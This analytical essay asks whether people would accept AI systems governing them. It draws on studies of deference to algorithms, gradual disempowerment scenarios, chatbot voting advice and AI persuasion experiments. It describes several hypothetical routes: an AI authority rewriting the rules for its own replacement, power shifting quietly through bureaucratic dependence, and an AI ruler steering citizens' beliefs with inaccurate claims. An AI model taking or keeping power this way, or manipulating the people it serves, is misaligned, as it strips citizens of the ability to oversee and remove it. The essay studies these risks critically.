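People already accept powerful institutions that they do not control. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for about 350 million people, and governments can take away its independence only by changing a treaty, which requires every EU country's approval. Since 1973, India's Supreme Court has claimed the power to strike down constitutional amendments, so even a huge majority in parliament cannot always overrule it.

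Citizens may have been learning for decades to accept machine authority. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota says that people vote every few years and otherwise leave decisions to politicians, regulators and experts. He calls this a "paradigm of deference" and fears that AI will fit easily into it. An official who at first checks a computer's recommendations may soon approve them all, partly because nobody rewards him for disagreeing.

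Sorota, who wants AI to help citizens debate and decide, also describes a limit to this deference. People want recognition as free and equal members of society, and he thinks populism is partly a revolt against distant experts who don't give it. An algorithm would be even more distant. He thinks even a perfectly clear explanation would not help much, because the decision would still be imposed on people. If he is right, people may quietly let machines take over and later become very angry about it.

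Courts and central banks are good precedents for limited AI authority but poor ones for the strongest forms of AI rule, because elected politicians can usually take back these institutions' powers. A 1998 law gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, and Parliament could repeal it with an ordinary vote. When the US Supreme Court blocked a federal income tax in 1895, Americans eventually amended their constitution to allow one. Even judges whom nobody can overrule will retire, and they depend on other people to enforce their rulings.

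The difference is partly one of degree. If an AI system set interest rates to meet a target chosen by parliament, and parliament could replace it, the system would have no more power than a central bank. Many people would probably get used to it, as they got used to central bankers. But an AI system with authority over everything could change the rules for replacing it.

A machine ruler's capability matters as well as its legal power. Rost argues that existing institutions have several separate checks, so a court or an election may still correct a problem that auditors miss. With a superintelligence, every check would depend on the same human ability to understand what it was doing, so they could all fail together. He tests such a ruler, even one with a limited role, against six requirements for good government and finds serious failures on four. He thinks better design might limit the machine's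 role and help institutions survive a crisis, but he does not think it could make the machine's reasons understandable to citizens or end its domination of them.

### Do people want to take part in politics at all?

The argument that people want a say may exaggerate how much they enjoy politics. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse used a 1998 national survey and group discussions to study how Americans wanted their government to work. Many did not want to be more involved. They disliked political arguments, thought most people agreed on the important goals, and saw debate and compromise as signs that something had gone wrong.

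In the survey, 86% agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, and 60% thought compromise was really selling out. Nearly a third (31%) thought government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions, and about as many would have left the decisions to successful business people.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that people were bothered most by politicians using power for their own benefit. People wanted capable decision-makers who gained nothing from their decisions, and preferred to leave the work to them. A well-designed AI system could seem to fit that description, since it would have no salary, no re-election campaign and no part in televised arguments. Consistent with this, people in König's German survey who thought citizens should leave governing to politicians were more willing to let AI replace politicians.

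This is probably the best evidence that ordinary people might welcome AI rule, but it doesn't show that they would. The statements about experts and business people each had only minority support. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse named their book after the stealth bomber because people wanted democracy to stay out of sight but still be there. People wanted to be able to step in if officials abused their power. The officials they had in mind were also human beings who understood ordinary people's lives and could lose their jobs.

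Later research suggests that some of this dislike is of politics as it is now. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants to Deliberate, and Why?*, asked Americans whether they agreed with similar statements and with their opposites. Many who wanted less talk also agreed that officials should debate major changes thoroughly. The people most frustrated with ordinary politics were often the most interested in taking part in a better kind of discussion, so they might prefer a citizens' assembly to a machine.

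Still, people can easily lose a power they want only for emergencies. Citizens who never expected to overrule an AI government might not notice for years that they had lost the ability to do so.

### If AI systems became members of society

If people came to see AI systems as beings with interests of their own, and not only as rulers or tools, the comparison with racial equality would become much closer. A law that barred every AI system from office, however wise or well liked, might then look like the old laws that barred people because of their race or sex. AI systems could also campaign for the right to hold office, a cause that now lacks a movement of those who would gain from it.

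In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues report that in 2023 about one in five US adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported a ban on creating it. Many people would therefore rather prevent the question of its rights from arising than grant those rights.

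Even if such a movement succeeded completely, the result would not be AI rule. Black Americans and women sought and won the right to vote and stand for office alongside everyone else, not the right to govern everyone else without elections. Voters could refuse to give an AI system permanent, unchecked power without being prejudiced against AI, just as they could refuse a human politician without being prejudiced against humans. An elected AI president who had to obey the courts and could lose the next election would be a remarkable change, but people would still share the final say.

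But equal votes for AI systems could lead to AI rule by another route. A company could make a million copies of an AI system in the week before an election, and if each had a vote, the copies might outnumber the human voters in a small country. Critics of votes for women also complained that women would outvote men, but nobody could rapidly increase the number of women. Voters who fully accepted that AI systems had feelings and deserved protection would still have a good reason to limit AI votes.

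## Could AI rule be accepted without a choice, and would that acceptance count?

The refusal objection depends on voters being asked whether to give an AI system power, or at least noticing a moment when they could say no. But an AI system could gain a great deal of power without a title like Diella's if offices handed it one procedure at a time and officials kept signing its decisions.

### How power can move without a vote

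Imagine a benefits office where 50 caseworkers each decide ten claims a day. It could lose its authority to a machine in four steps:

1. The office buys an AI system that recommends a decision on every claim. Caseworkers still read the files, and overrule the system when they disagree.
2. The recommendations are mostly right, so managers start asking for a written reason whenever a caseworker overrules one. A caseworker who wrongly overrules the system has to answer for the mistake, but one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system.
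3. Reading every file now looks wasteful, and the office cuts its staff to five. Each of them approves 100 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than five minutes per claim. Nobody trains new staff to decide claims without the system.
4. A person still approves every decision, as the law requires. But if the government wanted to switch the system off, five people working by hand could decide only 50 of the day's 500 claims.

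On paper, the system only gives advice. Nobody in the office wanted AI rule, and each step saved money. Parliament could still pay to hire and train new caseworkers, so the system would not yet have the final say. Taking the power back would be much harder if the same thing had happened in the courts, the police and the ministry that plans the hiring.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to a whole society without any AI system trying to seize power. It says institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because institutions need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did most of the work, and taxes on their profits paid for the state, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily.

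Governments would have strong reasons to accept this. AI officials would be cheap and would not take bribes or build their own power bases, and a country that kept slower human officials might fall behind its rivals. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar trap in business, where companies replace managers with AI because holding back would cost them money, and people eventually lose the skills to take over again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts an intermediate stage in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone, even if their work drifts from the values they would have expressed on their own.

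These arguments are about what could happen, and few measurements support them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast enough to make that assumption reasonable, but a war or a new law could still interrupt it.

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about taxes with the example of states that are funded by oil and so depend less on their citizens. Norway is only a partial counterexample. It has earned a fortune from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its history shows only that a new source of income need not destroy institutions that already work.

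A slow transfer of power also gives people time to object, and they would still be able to vote during most of it. But England's pupils defeated the exam algorithm quickly, partly because they all received their grades on the same morning. A gradual transfer might never give so many people a reason to object at the same time.

### Do officials overrule the machine?

The second step, in which overruling the system becomes too hard, is the easiest to check against real workplaces. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner again. Officers accept its scores about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). An outside audit, Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, gives the same figure and concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the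 decision, because a woman's protection depends on her score.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that officers defer to the machine, since careful officers would often agree with a system that was usually right. But VioGén has made serious mistakes. A judicial review of 98 killings found that it had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. The police train officers to overrule the system when the evidence calls for it, and some of these women might have lived if officers had done so more often.

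American judges are much more independent. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. They made about as many mistakes as judges who had not seen it. The review found no sign that judges relied too heavily on such tools. In Virginia, the tool's influence on sentences shrank over the years, whereas the benefits office example would predict that it would grow.

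Judges did not always overrule the tools for good reasons, so a human veto can limit a machine's power without improving decisions. In Virginia, judges were more likely to give a longer sentence than the tool advised when the offender was Black. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed useful details that it lacked, while others gave too much weight to details such as an address in another state.

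*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes earlier fieldwork in which staff at an American police department and a criminal court resisted algorithmic tools. Where they did adopt the tools, they tended to shift their own discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the job.

Ordinary people also reject much of the good advice AI gives them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public and a group of West Point cadets made an identification, saw an AI system's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice in 9% of trials and rejected correct advice in 45%. Cadets followed wrong advice less often (3.9%) but rejected correct advice just as often.

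The court studies may underestimate how much officials would defer to modern AI, because the tools in them were weak. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who does not, typical American pretrial tools give the first a higher risk score only 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge has good reason to overrule a tool like that, but would find it harder to justify overruling one that was right 95% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people still rely too much on automated advice from newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though how much depends on the task, the design and who is accountable.

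People say they want to keep control. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten participants preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this made them slower. But asking permission may not be enough to keep people in control. The system in the benefits office would also ask the five remaining caseworkers for permission, and it would do so 100 times a day.

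### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Elections are supposed to let the public correct all this, so it matters whether voters take advice from AI systems too. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 US adults in the month before the midterm elections. Only 8% were using chatbots for election information, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3% of all adults.

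Other surveys give much higher figures. In one cited by AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. "AI tools" may have included the summaries that now appear above search results, which many people read without thinking of themselves as chatbot users.

In April, 63% of US adults said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). But regular users may feel differently. In an October study by Yale University, about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly could ask one about their state's Senate race, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's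 *دراسة أميركية*.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) found almost no such advice in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Just before the election, 160 people put set questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Each question named one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. The two studies probably differ because the Yale participants could go back and forth with the chatbot and tell it much more about their views. CITP's follow-up, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers when asked after the election whom people *should* have voted for.

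A Californian who wanted to stop a Republican from becoming mayor of Los Angeles asked Claude which of the other candidates to support, and it told her to vote for the incumbent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She had already chosen her goal and needed help only with tactics. A voter who takes such advice has not given up her vote, any more than one who follows a newspaper's endorsement.

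Newspapers disagree with one another, however, while a few AI systems advise millions of people and can all lean the same way. Before Japan's election in February 2026, researchers gave five AI models the policy views of imaginary voters. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's APARC, reports that when those views were left-leaning, all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party, mainly because of the sources they could access. If the same few systems also advised ministers, they would be advising both the government and the people who are supposed to judge it.

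### Power without recognition

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks automated systems already govern people in important ways. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he uses that name for systems that exercise power by largely determining what we may know, what we may have and what our options will be. A search engine affects what a voter learns about a candidate, and a screening program can decide whether an employer reads a job application.

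Lazar says we should ask what any power is used for, how it is exercised and who has the right to exercise it. A good answer to one question does not settle the others. Even if a hiring program picked the best applicants by a fair procedure, an applicant could still ask who gave its owner so much control over her career. Lazar also argues that those who run such systems owe people an explanation that lets them judge whether the power over them is legitimate.

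One fair objection is that a search engine gives no orders and its users can go elsewhere. This objection is weaker for hiring programs, since an applicant cannot choose which program reads her application. Another objection is that the power really belongs to the companies that own these systems and can change them. This does not answer Lazar's question about who has the right to exercise the power, but it means that most of his examples fall short of AI rule. They show that people can live for years under automated power they never voted for, but not that they would do so if no person could change the system.

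Abiri builds on Lazar's work and explains why people might go along with such power without believing it rightful. Social media companies tried to convince people that their power was rightful by copying courts. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that hears appeals about deleted posts and publishes its decisions with reasons. Abiri thinks a body like this can help justify how a company controls speech, but not the fact that the company has that control.

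He thinks people are more likely to recognise an AI system's authority as rightful under three conditions:

- People know who wrote its rules, and the authors are institutions that already speak for the public, such as a parliament. A company's own rulebook does not meet this condition, however sensible it is.
- People can understand the reasons for its decisions. Modern AI makes this difficult because the systems are complicated and because companies keep their workings secret.
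- People can appeal to an impartial reviewer who can see the relevant records, correct the decision and get a bad rule changed.

Abiri warns that institutions can fake all of this by holding consultations that change nothing and appeals that nobody wins. Social media also suggests that power can survive without recognition, since billions of people still use the platforms despite the complaints. Something similar may be happening with chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 55% of people trusted them, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

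People can also come to see power as legitimate for poor reasons. Abiri cites an experiment in China in which people saw a government policy as more legitimate if it followed legal forms, even without independent courts or protected rights. Legal forms helped even when the policy was to censor online speech, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. An AI government could therefore win some recognition just by publishing its rules and following them.

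### Sour grapes

If people came to believe that an AI government was rightful, it would be legitimate in the descriptive sense, and the refusal objection would fail. Supporters of the government would probably also argue that people's acceptance shows it really is rightful. That depends on how people came to accept it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting something because they cannot have it, without noticing that this is the reason. His example was the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might. A citizen who cannot remove an AI government may similarly decide that elections were never worth the trouble. The small improvements in opinion that follow a new policy, such as New York's toll, may begin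 the same way.

Elster's account also suggests a way to tell whether a preference is adaptive. If the fox could easily reach the grapes and still left them, we would have no reason to think he disliked them only because they were out of reach. Likewise, people's acceptance of an AI government would be much better evidence that they really prefer it if they could vote it out and chose not to.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for less pay than men received for easier work. Jayamma did not complain, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that we cannot judge a society only by asking whether people are satisfied. She proposes checking what people are actually able to do and be, using a list that includes taking part in the political choices that govern their lives.

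Critics of this approach worry that it treats poor women as dupes. A woman who puts up with low pay may know that it is unfair and have decided not to risk her job by protesting. Wanting less can also be sensible, as when a middle-aged man gives up hoping to play professional football. A supporter of AI rule could add that Nussbaum's list already includes political participation as part of a good life, which is the very point in dispute. Elster's test avoids that problem because it depends only on whether people had another option.

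### Williams's test

The English philosopher Bernard Williams offered a different test, which concerns the ruler's part in producing acceptance. It appears in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), a collection published after his death. Applied to a government, it goes roughly like this:

1. A government has coercive power over its people and tells them a story that justifies this power.
2. The people believe the story.
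3. They believe it only because the government used its power to make them believe it.
4. Therefore their belief does not count as evidence that the power is justified.

Plato's guardians would fail the test, because their subjects accept them because of a myth that the city's founders taught. A government that fails the test may still be good. The guardians might rule very well, but they could not cite their subjects' approval as proof of that.

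The third step is the hardest to judge, because beliefs usually have several causes. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would still believe the story if they understood how they had come to believe it. A man who learns that his government invented the famine it claims to have saved him from will probably think less of the government, but he may not if he learns that it merely publicised a real success.

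#### A ruler who can talk to everyone

Past rulers had to persuade people through speeches, posters and broadcasts, which gave everyone the same message and no chance to ask questions. An AI ruler could hold a private conversation with every citizen. Two large studies from December 2025 measured how persuasive conversations with AI are.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, reports tests of chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Both teams measured opinion on a 100-point scale.

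| Conversation | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| United States: Trump supporters with a pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 points |
| United States: Harris supporters with a pro-Trump chatbot | 1.5 points |
| Canada and Poland: supporters of the rival candidate | about 10 points |
| Britain: average across the versions tested | 9.4 points |
| Britain: the most persuasive version | 15.9 points |

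Rand says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations averaged about six minutes and had perhaps three or four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. In the British study, around two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little. This is partly reassuring, since changing your mind because you learned something is not a sign of manipulation. But about 30% of the most persuasive version's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, and a ruler that wanted approval more than accuracy would have a reason to use that version.

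Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but most voters do not agree to. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one firm sent more than three million messages for its clients during the 2026 campaign and started about 35,000 conversations, roughly one for every 85 messages. Opinions about a single policy are also probably easier to change than a conviction that people should govern themselves.

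An AI government would have less trouble getting people's attention, because they would have to deal with it to renew a passport or claim a pension. It might also change their opinions without arguing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which a chatbot that helped people write also shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. Someone who asked an AI government for help writing a complaint about it might end up less angry.

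In an election campaign, the other side can use chatbots too, so some of the effects may cancel out. A government that controlled which AI systems its citizens could use would not face that competition. Williams's test would then be much harder to pass, because nobody could easily find out what people would have believed without the government's influence.

#### Schools do it too

Defenders of AI rule can fairly reply that governments have always shaped what their citizens believe. French schools in the late nineteenth century taught peasant children that they belonged to a nation, and many American children still pledge allegiance to the flag each morning. If acceptance never counted when a government had helped produce it, hardly any government, democratic or not, could cite its people's acceptance.

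This kind of teaching can be effective. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied new school textbooks that China introduced in different provinces in different years. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and found that those who had used the new textbooks thought better of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Most people who hear this would treat the students' approval as slightly weaker evidence that China is governed well, and they could treat approval of an AI government the same way.

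How much less weight that acceptance deserves depends on what other views people can hear. A French child in 1890 might have had a republican teacher, a royalist priest and a father who distrusted both. Teachers disagree, and teach children to read books that the government dislikes. A single AI system that taught the children, wrote the news and answered every question could change what it told everyone overnight. But an AI government that left schools, newspapers and rival chatbots alone would have no more influence over people's beliefs than many democracies have now, and its supporters could fairly ask that its public acceptance be given the same weight as theirs.

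Such a government could also meet Elster's condition by holding a vote every few years on whether to keep it. The vote would be a real choice only if people could then remove the government. In the benefits office, that would mean keeping far more than five caseworkers who could decide a claim by hand, and paying them for years to practise work that the machine did better.
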